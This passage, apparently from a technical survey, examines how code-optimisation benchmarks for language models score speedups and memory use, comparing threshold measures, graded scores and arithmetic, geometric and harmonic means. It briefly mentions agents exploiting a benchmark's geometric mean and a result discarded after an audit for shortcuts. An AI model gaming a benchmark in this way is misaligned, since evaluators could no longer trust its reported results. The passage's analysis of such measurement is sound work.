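B leads at low thresholds and A at high ones. Plotting fast_p for every p avoids having to choose, and the resulting curve also contains the fallback average. That average equals 1 plus the area under the curve to the right of p = 1. For model A, the curve is at 60 per cent from 1 to 1.05, at 40 per cent from there to 1.5, and at 20 per cent from there to 10, so

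1 + 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.4 + 8.5 × 0.2 = 2.91

The last term is 1.7, so nearly all of A's gain comes from thresholds that only one program reaches. Publishing the curve would let readers see whether an average speedup comes from gains in many programs or very large gains in a few.

Real results can change sharply with the threshold. *HPC-Bench* combines it with repeated sampling. If c of N outputs for a task are correct and have a speedup of at least p, then

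Fast@k = 1 − C(N−c, k) / C(N, k)

This score uses the pass@k formula with a stricter definition of success. On single-threaded programs, three models scored between 0.67 and 0.72 at a threshold of 1.0, but only 0.10 to 0.17 at a threshold of 1.5. Most of their successes were therefore small improvements or programs no slower than before.

When the same models could spread the work over 16 processor threads, the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 fell from about 0.35 to 0.25 between those thresholds, while their average best speedup fell only from 2.7 to 2.6. A handful of programs kept that average up, including a matrix multiplication that became 49.6 times as fast, so the average did not reflect the lost successes that lowered the threshold scores.

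The baseline also affects a threshold score. In KernelBench's original results, DeepSeek R1 beat the standard mode of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, on 12 per cent of the simplest tasks. It beat PyTorch's own compiler on 38 per cent, because the compiler's fixed overhead slows very small kernels. Later benchmarks have kept the measure but changed what it compares, so scores do not carry over from one benchmark to another. *D2K-Bench* (2026), for example, reports it at thresholds of 1, 1.5 and 2, relative to the first correct programs from the model Fable 5.

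Sampling more outputs also raises threshold scores. Ouyang and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 beat the baseline on 4 per cent of the medium-difficulty tasks with one output per task and on 37 per cent with a hundred outputs per task. *KernelZero* (2026) includes the number of outputs in the measure's name, so fast_2@1 is the share of tasks on which a single output is correct and more than twice as fast as the baseline.

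### Two meanings of "10 per cent faster"

Papers differ in what they mean by a 10 per cent threshold. *ECO* (Kim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025), which presents a prompting method unrelated to the ECCO benchmark, requires running time to fall by more than 10 per cent, which means a speedup above 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Yang and colleagues require a speedup of at least 1.1, which is a time saving of about 9.1 per cent. A program whose running time falls from 100 seconds to 90.5 has a speedup of 1.105, so it meets the second threshold but not the first.

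Shypula and colleagues use the time-saving version to select their training pairs, but for the evaluation they write only that a program must be "at least 10% faster". The choice of version hardly matters for a model that usually doubles a program's speed, but it could matter for one that makes many edits with gains of about 10%.

Benchmarks also differ in how they treat ties. KernelBench counts only speedups greater than the threshold p, while *HPC-Bench* also counts speedups equal to p. At a threshold of 2, model B would score 0 under the first rule and 80 per cent under the second. Measured speedups are rarely exactly 2, but a model that returns the original program has a true speedup of exactly 1. At a threshold of 1, whether the unchanged program counts as a success therefore depends on random variation in the timing.

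### Matching an expert

A fixed threshold treats all tasks alike, although one program may have room for a speedup of 50 and another for only 1.3. GSO, the benchmark of repository tasks by Shetty and colleagues, sets a separate target for each task by using an expert's change as the reference solution. A model succeeds on a task if

expert's running time / model's running time ≥ p, and the program is correct

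When a task has several performance tests, the ratio is a harmonic mean over them, so that one very large speedup doesn't hide a slowdown elsewhere. The main measure, OPT@K, sets p at 0.95 and reports the share of tasks on which at least one of K attempts succeeds. A model that is 5 per cent short of the expert's speed therefore still passes. Shetty and colleagues found that raw speedups varied considerably between machines while OPT@K stayed stable, presumably because changing the machine affects the expert's program and the model's similarly.

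The measure gives no credit for partial progress. If the expert's change gives a speedup of 10, a model that reaches 9 fails, just like a model that breaks the project. In 2025, Claude 4.0 produced correct changes on 70 per cent of the tasks but scored below 5 per cent on OPT@1. A model that beats the expert's speedup gets no extra credit, so Shetty and colleagues publish the speedups separately.

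The ranking also depends on how good the experts were. If an expert had reached a speedup of 2 on all five tasks in the opening example, A would match the expert on one task and B on four. If the expert had reached 10 on A's best task and 3 on the others, A would still match on one, and B on none. OPT@K measures how often a model matches the code of particular experts, which may itself leave room for improvement.

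COFFE's measure for programs written from a description has a similar structure. Peng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *COFFE*, argue that separate figures make it hard to compare a model that is usually correct but slow with one that is fast but often wrong. Their efficient@k uses the pass@k formula again:

efficient@k = 1 − C(n−c_f, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of outputs for a task, and c_f is the number that are correct and faster than the best available human solution. Speed is measured by the number of instructions the processor executes, which varies less than running time. The score has a continuous range from 0 to pass@k, but it too is a threshold measure because each output either counts or does not.

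COFFE's threshold is stricter for tasks that ask for a complete program than for tasks that ask for a single function. Single-function tasks have one human solution each, while complete-program tasks have 67 on average, and the model has to beat the best one. Peng and colleagues conclude that models write less efficient code for complete programs, but at least part of the difference in efficient@k could come from the harder target.

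### Graded scores

A graded score gives partial credit, so a program that comes close to the best known solution earns more than one that is barely acceptable. Du, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Mercury*, collected an average of 18.4 human solutions for each of 256 LeetCode problems and timed them all. A model's program with running time t then scores

(slowest − t) / (slowest − fastest)

where slowest and fastest are the longest and shortest running times among the human solutions. Any t outside that range moves to the nearer end, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. A wrong program gets 0. The average over all outputs and tasks is called Beyond, and it can equal the pass rate only if every correct program is at least as fast as the fastest human solution.

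Beyond scores a program by where its running time falls between those of the slowest and fastest human solutions. This is not a percentile, although Du and colleagues describe it as one, as does the *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026), which still uses the measure. Suppose five human solutions take 100, 110, 120, 130 and 1,100 milliseconds, and a model's program takes 200. The program beats one solution out of five, so its percentile is 20, but its Beyond score is (1,100 − 200)/(1,100 − 100) = 0.9 because one very slow solution stretches the scale. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the formula assumes running times are spread evenly between the extremes. A correct program as slow as the slowest human solution scores 0, the same as an incorrect one.

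Beyond does detect changes that the pass rate misses. Du and colleagues trained models on pairs of solutions in which the faster one was marked as preferable. StarCoder2-3B's pass rate rose from 43.1 to 48.8 per cent, but its Beyond score fell from 33.4 to 32.4. Dividing Beyond by the pass rate gives the average score of the correct programs, which dropped from 0.77 to 0.66. The same training raised DeepseekCoder-33B's pass rate from 67.0 to 72.3 per cent and its Beyond score from 48.5 to 66.5. Its correct programs became much faster, and their average score rose from 0.72 to 0.92.

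EvalPerf ranks a program's speed against that of existing correct solutions. In *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) collected correct solutions to each task from 21 open models and sorted them into groups of similar speed. A new program matches a group if it beats the group's slowest member. Its differential performance score is the percentage of the collected solutions that are in the fastest group it matches or in any slower group.

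For example, suppose four of ten reference programs take 10 seconds, three take 5, two take 2 and one takes 1. From slowest to fastest, the cumulative percentages are 40, 70, 90 and 100. A program that takes 1.9 seconds scores 90, and so does one that takes 1.1 seconds, because neither beats the fastest reference. Grouping makes the score insensitive to small differences in timing, and Liu and colleagues obtained nearly identical averages on four different computers. It also means that a score of 90 ranks a program against those written by older language models and doesn't show how far it is from the best possible solution.

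The differential performance score averages only the tasks that a model passed, so on its own it does not combine correctness and speed. Liu and colleagues compare models two at a time on the tasks that both solved, as *DSEffi-Bench* does, which excludes failures from the comparison. According to *SelfCodeAlign* (2024), the default procedure includes a task only if the model produced at least 10 correct programs out of 100. A model that is wrong 90 per cent of the time on a task can therefore still get a high efficiency score for it. Scoring wrong outputs as 0 would make the score reflect both correctness and speed.

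### Programs stopped at the time limit

Every evaluation has to stop programs that run too long, so their true running times are unknown. These times are right-censored, meaning the evaluator knows only that they are at least as long as the limit. If a program would have needed an hour and the evaluator stops it after two seconds, recording two seconds makes it look 1,800 times as fast as it is. *How Efficient Is LLM-Generated Code?* (Qiu, Zeng et al., 2024) points out that some earlier benchmarks made this mistake and so overestimated efficiency.

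Their benchmark, ENAMEL, uses a score that reaches 0 exactly at the limit, so it makes no difference how much longer the program would have run. Each task has several levels of tests with increasingly large inputs. At each level, a correct program scores

(T − t) / (T − t*), or 0 if t ≥ T

where T is the time limit, t is the program's time on the slowest test of that level, and t* is the equivalent time for an expert's reference solution. The limit is a fixed multiple of the reference solution's longest time on the task. If that multiple is 2 and the reference solution needs at most 1 second, a program might score as follows:

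| Level | Reference solution | Program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 s | 0.56 s | (2 − 0.56)/(2 − 0.2) = 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 s | 1.4 s | (2 − 1.4)/(2 − 0.5) = 0.4 |
| 3 | 1 s | stopped at 2 s | 0 |

The program's overall score is a weighted average of its scores at each level, which is 0.4 with equal weights. Once a program reaches the time limit at one level, the evaluator skips the later levels and scores them 0, since their larger inputs would take longer. A program faster than the reference solution can score above 1.

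ENAMEL distinguishes programs that are too slow from programs that are wrong. A preliminary level checks correctness on small inputs, and a program that passes it still counts as correct in the pass rate if it later times out. A wrong answer at any level makes the whole score 0. In the Fibonacci task, the textbook recursive program recalculates the same numbers repeatedly. It can handle the preliminary inputs, which go up to the 10th number, but the first scored level goes up to the 30th and is meant to make it time out. The program therefore counts as correct but earns no credit for efficiency. Mercury counts timeouts as execution errors, so a program that exceeds the time limit lowers both the pass rate and the Beyond score.

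Censoring affects PIE's fallback average and the threshold measures less, because a program stopped after running longer than the baseline can't count as an improvement, whatever its exact time would have been. The time limit only has to be longer than the baseline's running time. If the baseline itself reaches the limit, the evaluator can give only a lower bound on the speedup.

ENAMEL's results also depend on its reference solutions, which an expert wrote to be fast. The tasks come from HumanEval, and 34 of HumanEval's own solutions exceed ENAMEL's time limit. GPT-4 had a pass rate of 0.831 and an efficiency score of 0.454, so its correct programs averaged about 0.55. They would probably have scored higher against ordinary human solutions.

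### Estimating the best of several outputs

The efficiency score that Qiu and colleagues report for a model is eff@k, the expected score of the best of k outputs, averaged over tasks. It extends pass@k to graded scores: if every output scored either 0 or 1, the two would be identical. As with pass@k, the estimate uses a larger number n of outputs. Qiu and colleagues sort their scores from lowest to highest as e(1), …, e(n), and compute

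eff@k = Σ C(r−1, k−1) / C(n, k) × e(r), summed over r from k to n

The formula averages the best score over every possible selection of k outputs. The output in position r is the best of a selection when the other k − 1 outputs all come from the r − 1 positions below it, which happens in C(r−1, k−1) ways. Dividing this count by C(n, k), the number of possible selections, gives the output's weight.

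Suppose three outputs score 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and k is 2. The three possible pairs have best scores of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, which average 0.67. The formula gives the same result: 1/3 × 0.4 + 2/3 × 0.8 = 0.67.

An estimator is unbiased if it gives the right value on average over many repetitions of the experiment. The eff@k estimator is unbiased because the n outputs are independent draws from the same model, so any k of them are as good a sample as k fresh outputs. The expected best score in each selection of k is therefore the value eff@k is meant to measure. Averaging over the selections does not change that expected value, even though the selections overlap.

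Averaging also reduces noise. Qiu and colleagues prove that the variance of the averaged estimate is at most k/n times the variance from a single set of k outputs. PIE's best-of-8 results use eight outputs per program, so n equals k and there is only one set to average over. Drawing 40 outputs per program and applying the same formula to the fallback scores would cut each program's sampling variance to a fifth or less.

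## How should speedups be averaged over tasks?

PIE's fallback average is an arithmetic mean, one of three means in common use. For speedups s₁ to sₙ on n tasks, they are

arithmetic mean = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n

geometric mean = (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

harmonic mean = n / (1/s₁ + … + 1/sₙ)

Unless all the speedups are equal, the arithmetic mean is the largest of the three and the harmonic mean the smallest. Suppose a model edits two programs that each took 10 seconds. One now takes 2.5 seconds, a speedup of 4, and the other takes 40 seconds, a speedup of 0.25.

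| Mean | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2.13 | How much more work gets done if each new program runs for the same length of time? |
| Geometric | 1.00 | What is the average factor of change, if a doubling and a halving cancel out? |
| Harmonic | 0.47 | How much faster does the whole set finish, if every baseline program took the same time? |

The harmonic mean equals the overall speedup for a user who runs both programs once. The total time rises from 20 seconds to 42.5, and 20/42.5 is 0.47. The same is true for any number of tasks with the same baseline time b. If the speedups are s₁ to sₙ, the new times are b/s₁ to b/sₙ, so the ratio of the totals is nb / (b/s₁ + … + b/sₙ), and b cancels to leave the harmonic mean.

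The arithmetic mean applies to a stranger situation, in which each new program runs for the same length of time. If each runs for an hour, one does work that took its baseline four hours, and the other does work that took its baseline 15 minutes. Together they do 4.25 hours of baseline work in two hours, a speedup of 2.13. To fill those two hours, the user has to run the faster program 16 times as often as the slower one.

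The ratio of total times is a weighted harmonic mean of the speedups, with each task weighted by its share of the total baseline time. If a program that took 90 seconds becomes four times faster and one that took 10 seconds becomes four times slower, the total falls from 100 seconds to 62.5, a speedup of 1.6. If the baseline times are swapped, the total rises to 362.5 seconds, a speedup of 0.28.

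### The two models again

The three means rank the two models from the previous section differently. With a fallback score of 1.0, model A's speedups are 10, 1.5, 1.05, 1 and 1, and model B's are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.91 | 1.80 |
| Geometric mean | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Total time, if each baseline takes 100 s | 372 s | 300 s |

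A's tenfold speedup saves 90 seconds. Making that program infinitely fast would save only another 10 seconds and raise A's harmonic mean to 1.38, still well below B's.

A ranking of real models can change in the same way. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, gave 16 coding agents 32 scientific programs to speed up. Their main score is the average share of running time saved, with 0 for a program that is wrong or no faster. They show that with fallback scores

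harmonic mean = 1 / (1 − average share of time saved)

so the two measures always produce the same ranking. Claude Sonnet 5.5 saved 67.4 per cent on average and Claude Opus 5.5 saved 59.4 per cent, which correspond to harmonic means of 3.07 and 2.46. By the geometric mean, Opus leads by 3.94 to 3.83. Sonnet reached a speedup of at least 1.25 on every task and Opus on only 27, so Opus must have made up the difference with larger gains elsewhere. Its geometric lead is small, and with one run per task it could be chance.

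### The dispute over the geometric mean

People who compare computers have argued about these means for decades. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for results expressed relative to a baseline because, unlike the arithmetic mean, it gives the same comparison whichever machine is the baseline. In the example of the two 10-second programs, the new versions have an arithmetic mean speedup of 2.13 over the originals. If the new versions become the baseline, the originals have speedups of 0.25 and 4, which also average 2.13, so each set looks more than twice as fast as the other.

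*KernelGenBench* (2026), a benchmark of programs for AI chips, defends the geometric mean with a similar example. Speedups of 0.5 and 2 have an arithmetic mean of 1.25, an apparent gain, but a geometric mean of 1, because halving one program's speed cancels doubling the other's. Yet if both programs originally took 10 seconds, their total time rises from 20 seconds to 25, which the geometric mean does not show.

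In *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, Smith (1988) held that one computer is faster than another if it finishes the same set of programs in less time, so a good summary has to agree with total time. He illustrated this with three computers and two programs that each perform 100 million arithmetic operations. The means in the table are in millions of operations per second.

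| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on program 1 | 1 s | 10 s | 20 s |
| Time on program 2 | 1,000 s | 100 s | 20 s |
| Total time | 1,001 s | 110 s | 40 s |
| Arithmetic mean | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

The arithmetic mean makes computer 1 look ten times as fast as computer 3, although computer 1 takes 25 times as long to finish. The geometric mean rates computers 1 and 2 as equal, although their total times differ by a factor of 9.1. Only the harmonic mean matches the total times. Smith called the geometric mean "consistently wrong", though he conceded that it is consistent whatever the baseline.

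*Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement, describes two computers with the same tie and 9.1-fold gap. They would perform equally only if users ran the first program 100 times as often as the second. On Smith's figures, both computers would then need 1,100 seconds. The supplement advises measuring a real workload and weighting each program by how often it runs.

The main argument for the geometric mean is that benchmark designers seldom know how often anyone will run each task. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, defends it for sets of unrelated programs. In a widely used set, one program takes 503 seconds on a particular machine and another takes 113, but nobody would say that the longer one is 4.5 times as important. He therefore wants the same percentage improvement to count equally in every program. He objects that a 2024 article by Eeckhout recommending the harmonic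 mean assumes that users run all the programs one after another.

Differences in running time between programs are a good reason not to add up raw times. They are a weaker objection to the harmonic mean of speedups, which already treats every baseline program as if it took the same time. The remaining dispute is over how to value repeated gains. Halving a 100-second program's running time saves 50 seconds, and halving it again saves 25. The geometric mean counts both halvings equally, while the harmonic mean counts the seconds saved. If running time matters because of electricity or waiting, seconds seem the better measure. If the benchmark is meant to compare skill at optimisation, the second halving may well show as much skill as the first.

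Fleming and Wallace's point about the baseline matters less when a model edits an existing program, because that program is the obvious baseline. It matters more when several programs are on equal terms, as in *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026), which compares bug fixes by four models and by human developers. The study tests for differences in the logarithms of the running times, so equal ratios count equally, as they do in a geometric mean.

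PIE averages speedups arithmetically, which neither Smith nor Nematallah would do. PIE's fallback average estimates the mean speedup per task, which readers can easily mistake for the speedup of all the tasks together.

### What SWE-fficiency and AlgoTune chose

Both benchmarks use the harmonic mean, but of different ratios. For SWE-fficiency, Ma and colleagues divide the model's speedup by the expert's on each task and take the harmonic mean of the results. They call this the most appropriate mean for such ratios, citing Smith and Eeckhout. Smith's article only partly supports them, because he advised computing the total time or the harmonic mean before dividing by a reference.

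The order matters because dividing by the expert's speedup before averaging gives great weight to speedups the model missed. Suppose a model matches the expert on nine tasks but leaves the code unchanged on a tenth, where the expert achieved a speedup of 100. Its ratio is 1 on each of the nine tasks and 0.01 on the tenth.

| Mean of the ten ratios | Value |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.90 |
| Geometric | 0.63 |
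| Harmonic | 0.09 |

A harmonic score of 0.09 means that if every task took equally long after the expert's change, the model's versions would take 11 times as long in total. One task accounts for almost all of the extra time, so the score doesn't mean that the model typically achieves 9 per cent of the expert's speedup.

One expert change in SWE-fficiency sped up a program by a factor of 249,000. A model that left that program unchanged and matched the expert on the other 497 tasks would score 0.002. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues count any ratio below 0.001 as 0.001, which raises the score to 0.33. The limit is sensible, but its exact value largely determines such a model's score.

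Changing the reference that speedups are measured against can also change a ranking by harmonic mean. Liu, Li and colleagues compared 12 agents using two references on an earlier version of Accelerate Bench. GPT-6 Astra had a higher harmonic mean than Tencent's Hy4-Preview relative to the baseline programs (1.68 against 1.57), but a lower one relative to the best speedup that any agent achieved on each task (0.79 against 0.81). Kimi K3 fell to last place under the second reference because it failed on a program that another agent had made 89 times as fast. A ranking by geometric mean would not have changed, because switching to another common reference divides every agent's mean by the same number.

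AlgoTune has 154 tasks in mathematics, physics, computer science and related fields. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes its score as the harmonic mean of the speedups over the baseline programs. An unchanged program counts as about 1, however much it could have been improved, and one enormous speedup barely raises the score. This suits a benchmark meant to reward progress on many tasks, though it gives little credit for an exceptional discovery on one.

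### Missing tasks

Every mean becomes unreliable if models can leave out different tasks. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent stacks on 12 slow C programs. An agent stack is a language model plus the framework that lets it edit files and run commands. The paper's leaderboard, published in July 2026, gives the number of tasks on which each stack was fastest, with ties split, and the geometric mean of the stack's speedups over the tasks with a valid result. The last two columns of the table are recalculated from the individual speedups published in the paper.

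| Agent stack | Tasks won | Valid tasks | Published mean | Missing tasks count as 1.0 | Only the ten tasks GLM-5.1 completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode + GLM-5.1 | 0 | 10 | 9.9 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| OpenCode + GPT-5.5 | 4 | 11 | 9.2 | 7.7 | 13.7 (nine tasks) |
| Codex + GPT-5.5 | 4 | 12 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 11.4 |
| OpenCode + Opus 4.7 | 2.5 | 12 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 10.3 |
| Claude Code + Opus 4.7 | 1.5 | 12 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
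| OpenCode + Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 12 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 7.9 |
| OpenCode + DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 12 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.9 |

GLM-5.1 has the highest published mean speedup, although it was not the fastest on any task, because it has no results for two tasks where speedups were low. The other six stacks achieved only 1.1 to 1.3 on one of these tasks and 1.0 to 2.3 on the other, which lowered their means. A stack that comes a close second on every task can deserve the highest mean, and GLM-5.1 was steady, with speedups between 10 and 13 on nine of its ten tasks, but it ranks fourth on the tasks it completed. It also ranks fourth if the missing tasks count as 1.0. Cui and colleagues warn that its mean is not directly comparable with the others, and that all their results come from single runs.

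Switching to another mean does not solve the problem of missing tasks. Counting GLM-5.1's two missing tasks as 1.0 lowers its arithmetic mean from 10.6 to 9.0 and its harmonic mean from 8.7 to 3.8. The harmonic mean falls further because small speedups dominate it, so it is inflated most by leaving out tasks on which the model would have achieved little speedup.

The scoring of a single missing task also determines which framework looks better for GPT-5.5. Cui and colleagues discarded one of its OpenCode results after an audit for shortcuts. On the 11 tasks that both frameworks completed, OpenCode leads Codex by 9.2 to 7.8. If the discarded result counts as a failure with a score of 1.0, Codex leads by 8.2 to 7.7. It should count as a failure because the agent was responsible for it.

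Some benchmarks prevent such gaps. *AscendGYM* (2026), which tests programs for Huawei's AI processors, takes the geometric mean over all tasks, with a value of 1 for those where an agent found no improvement. *D2K-Bench* adds a comparison of only the models that solved all 26 tasks, which is fair but excludes any model with even one failure. Others, including KernelGenBench and the benchmark in *Pattern-Driven Evaluation of LLM Code Optimization* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), still average over correct programs only.

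Evaluators also have to decide which missing results count against the agent. Accelerate Bench replaces runs that stop because of an infrastructure fault, but it counts three Claude Opus 5.5 runs as failures because the provider's safety system stopped them. Leaving those three tasks out would raise the model's geometric mean from 3.94 to about 4.5.

### Outliers and what to show beside a mean

An outlier is a result far from the rest, such as a speedup of 1,000 when most are below 10. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) reports a geometric mean of 4.40 over 209 programming problems, with a largest speedup of 1,062. This outlier alone adds 5.1 to the arithmetic mean, which is more than the geometric mean itself. If the speedup on that problem had been 1 instead, the geometric mean would be about 3 per cent lower and the harmonic mean at most about 2 per cent lower.

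Very slow programs affect the harmonic mean most. If nine programs become twice as fast and a tenth becomes 100 times slower, the arithmetic mean is 1.80, the geometric mean 1.18 and the harmonic mean 0.10. The harmonic mean is therefore robust only against unusually high speedups. Replacing the slow program's speedup with a fallback score removes the problem but hides the slowdown.

Shetty and colleagues chose the harmonic mean to combine speedups across a task's tests in GSO because agents could exploit the geometric mean. If an edit makes one test 1,000 times as fast and another ten times slower, the geometric mean of the speedups is 10, while the harmonic mean is 0.2. Liu, Li and colleagues point out that the harmonic mean can still hide a slowdown. Speedups of 0.75 and 1,000 have a harmonic mean of 1.5, even though the first test became a third slower, so detecting such slowdowns requires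 a separate rule or count.

Comparing the median speedup with the mean helps show whether a few large gains account for the mean. In *CompoundingKernel* the median is 3.78, fairly close to the geometric mean of 4.40. *Compiler-Grounded Hierarchical Diagnosis for LLM-Based Triton Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports almost the same geometric mean, 4.35 over 37 results, but a median of only 2.73, so a typical task gained noticeably less. Thirteen of those results exceed a speedup of 5, while others are close to 1. But the median stays at 1 if a model fails on more than half the tasks, no matter how well it does on the rest.

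A plot with one dot per task, like the one in *CompoundingKernel*, shows all of this at once. The share of tasks that became slower should be reported beside it, calculated from the measured times before any fallback score replaces them. SWE-fficiency reports this share for each model, from 1 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus to 18 per cent for DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A task that became faster overall can still have slower test cases. Liu, Li and colleagues examined 342 such results from Accelerate Bench and found at least one slower test case in 102 of them, though only 28 had a case more than 5 per cent slower. None of the 107 programs with an overall speedup of at least 2 had a slower case.

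A mean over a few dozen tasks also depends on which tasks the benchmark happens to contain. The bootstrap estimates this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score. For Accelerate Bench, the resulting interval for Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6.1 Sol in average time saved is 0.1 to 18.2 percentage points. By contrast, *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025), a study of loop optimisation, resamples 40 speedup measurements for each of its 150 programs but keeps the programs fixed, so its interval covers variation between runs but not how the result would change with other programs.

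## How is memory measured and weighed against speed?

The averages used for speedups also work for memory reductions, but an evaluator first has to measure each program's memory use, and tools differ in what they count.

### What the tools count

A program first reserves a range of addresses, and the operating system supplies physical memory for each part of that range only once the program uses it. The profiler in *Unlocking Python's Cores* (2026), a study of running Python on several processor cores, therefore records three figures: virtual memory, which is everything the program has reserved; resident memory, which is the part held in physical memory; and swap, which is the part the system has moved to disk.

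Peak resident memory is the most convenient of these, because Linux records each process's maximum and an evaluator can read it after the program ends. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare 13 current models on 9,455 correct programs in seven languages. The measure shows roughly how much physical memory a device needs to run the program, but it leaves out anything moved to disk and can miss helper processes that the program starts. *DUALVIEW* (2026), in which models predict a program's performance without running it, includes these processes by counting the resident memory of the program and all its helpers together.

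The alternative is to trace allocations, recording every request for memory and every release. Python has a built-in tracer, tracemalloc. *Triangulating Python Performance Issues with Scalene* (2022) compares the two approaches on a program that creates a 512 MB array and then accesses varying amounts of it, from none to all. Tools based on resident memory often reported far less than 512 MB, and sometimes more. Three tools that traced allocations came within 6 per cent of the array's size, two of them within 1 per cent.

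The paper treats the resident figures as errors, which is fair if the aim is to find the line of code that requested the memory. If the aim is to check whether a program fits on a phone, the lower, resident figure is arguably the right one, since untouched memory takes up almost no physical space. Tracers also differ in which allocations they record. Tracemalloc misses memory that a library written in C takes directly from the system, unless the library reports it. The three tracers in the 512 MB test record such requests too, because they intercept the system's own allocation functions.

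Peak memory, however it is measured, describes a single moment in a program's run. The Scalene paper gives the example of a program that creates and discards a 4 GB object, then creates another that is eight bytes larger. Removing the second object would lower the peak by only eight bytes, a memory reduction of 1.00, even though the program would hold 4 GB for much less of its run.

### The interpreter's own memory

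A Python program runs inside an interpreter, which needs memory before the program has stored anything. An evaluator can count the whole process or only the memory above the starting level. If the interpreter takes a fixed 10 MB, the two methods give these memory reductions:

| Program's data | Whole process | Above the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MB cut to 5 MB | 20/15 = 1.33 | 10/5 = 2.0 |
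| 1,000 MB cut to 500 MB | 1,010/510 = 1.98 | 1,000/500 = 2.0 |
| 10 MB cut to 0.01 MB | 20/10.01 = 2.00 | 10/0.01 = 1,000 |

For large data, it hardly matters whether a benchmark measures the whole process's memory or subtracts the starting level first. For small data, the whole-process figure limits how large a reduction can appear. If a program holds 10 MB of data and its interpreter takes another 10 MB, no edit can reduce memory by more than a factor of 2. Subtracting the starting level removes this limit but produces enormous ratios when the new program needs almost no additional memory. Sarıkayak and colleagues subtract it in SWE-Opt, which may help explain why the experts' edits there reduce peak memory by an average factor of 171.

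Rua and colleagues measure the memory used by the whole process, including the language's runtime system. They compare models in duels between two correct programs for the same problem in the same language, and the program with the lower figure wins. On LeetCode problems, every model won between 49 and 51 per cent of its duels on peak memory, so the measure did not separate the models. A likely reason is the runtime's own memory, which is the same for both programs and can be much larger than the data in a small problem.

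A fixed memory overhead distorts the comparison more when it affects only one side. In EffiBench, Huang and colleagues compared seven commercial models on 210 problems that all seven had solved, and every model averaged 1.90 times the peak memory of the human solutions. Seven models from two companies are unlikely to waste memory to exactly the same degree. An overhead shared with the human solutions can't explain the result, because it would pull the ratio towards 1. Perhaps the models' programs loaded something the human solutions did not, such as extra libraries. When the same framework was used to measure 17 models on an extended version of HumanEval, the average ratios were between 0.91 and 1.06.

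### Sampling, tracing and separate runs

Evaluators usually track memory use over time by reading it at regular intervals, so they miss anything that happens between readings. If the readings are 50 milliseconds apart, a 10-millisecond spike has a one in five chance of being caught. The profiler in *Unlocking Python's Cores* uses that interval, but each reading takes about 2 milliseconds, so the real gap is about 52. At that rate, GPT-4's correct programs in EffiBench, which ran for 0.37 seconds on average, would get about seven readings each. *EffiBench-X* (Qing, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes a reading every 0.1 milliseconds. A maximum recorded by the operating system or an allocation tracer doesn't depend on the interval.

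Sarıkayak and colleagues set the interval between memory readings for each task by dividing the baseline program's running time by 60, keeping the result between 0.2 and 50 milliseconds. They use the same interval for the edited program, which keeps the settings equal but gives a faster program fewer readings. An edited program that runs 20 times faster gets about three readings per call, and one that runs 100 times faster may finish before the second reading.

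Measuring memory can also slow a program down. The Scalene paper reports running times with different memory tools switched on, as multiples of the normal running time, over ten standard Python benchmarks:

| Tool | Median slowdown | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Scalene | 1.32 | 1.09 to 4.03 |
| Fil | 2.71 | 1.75 to 3.05 |
| Memray | 3.98 | 2.43 to 5.36 |
| memory_profiler | 37.11 | 1.01 to over 150 |

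Turning on tracemalloc slowed some programs by a factor of four. These slowdowns vary widely between programs, so they don't cancel out when a speedup is calculated. Two programs that normally take the same time could differ by a factor of 2.2 under Memray (5.36/2.43). If an edit made fewer requests for memory, its measured speedup would be too large, because the tracer would have less to record.

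Time and memory therefore need to be measured in separate runs. Rua and colleagues use one pass for time and energy and another for peak memory. Sarıkayak and colleagues time many calls of a function first, then make one more call with the tracer on. A separate run may matter less for tools that only monitor a program from outside. The profiler in *Unlocking Python's Cores* did not measurably delay a program that slept for ten seconds, but this is a mild test because a sleeping program barely uses the processor.

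Time and memory should be measured under the same settings, even in separate runs. Sarıkayak and colleagues switch off Python's garbage collector, which finds and frees memory the program can no longer reach, while they time a function, then switch it back on before measuring memory. The reported time therefore excludes the time spent on collection, while the reported memory reflects any savings from it. The effect is probably small in most cases, because Python frees most memory without the collector.

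Peak memory needs fewer repeated measurements than running time. Rua and colleagues measured peak memory five times for each of GPT-6 Astra's programs for 20 LeetCode problems per language. The typical difference between a single reading and the mean ranged from 0.1 per cent in TypeScript to 1 per cent in C++. Outliers were larger in Java and C#, where 5 per cent of readings differed from the mean by more than 5.7 per cent and 7 per cent respectively. They concluded from this pilot that one reading per program was enough, provided that small differences count as ties. Two TypeScript programs tie if their peaks are within 0.7 per cent of each other, and two C# programs if they are within 9.8 per cent.

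### Adding up memory or averaging it

EffiBench and SWE-Opt both summarise memory use over a whole run, but in different ways. Let m(t) be the memory in use at time t and T the length of the run. For each program, Huang and colleagues compute total memory usage, the area under the memory curve:

total memory usage = ∫₀ᵀ m(t) dt

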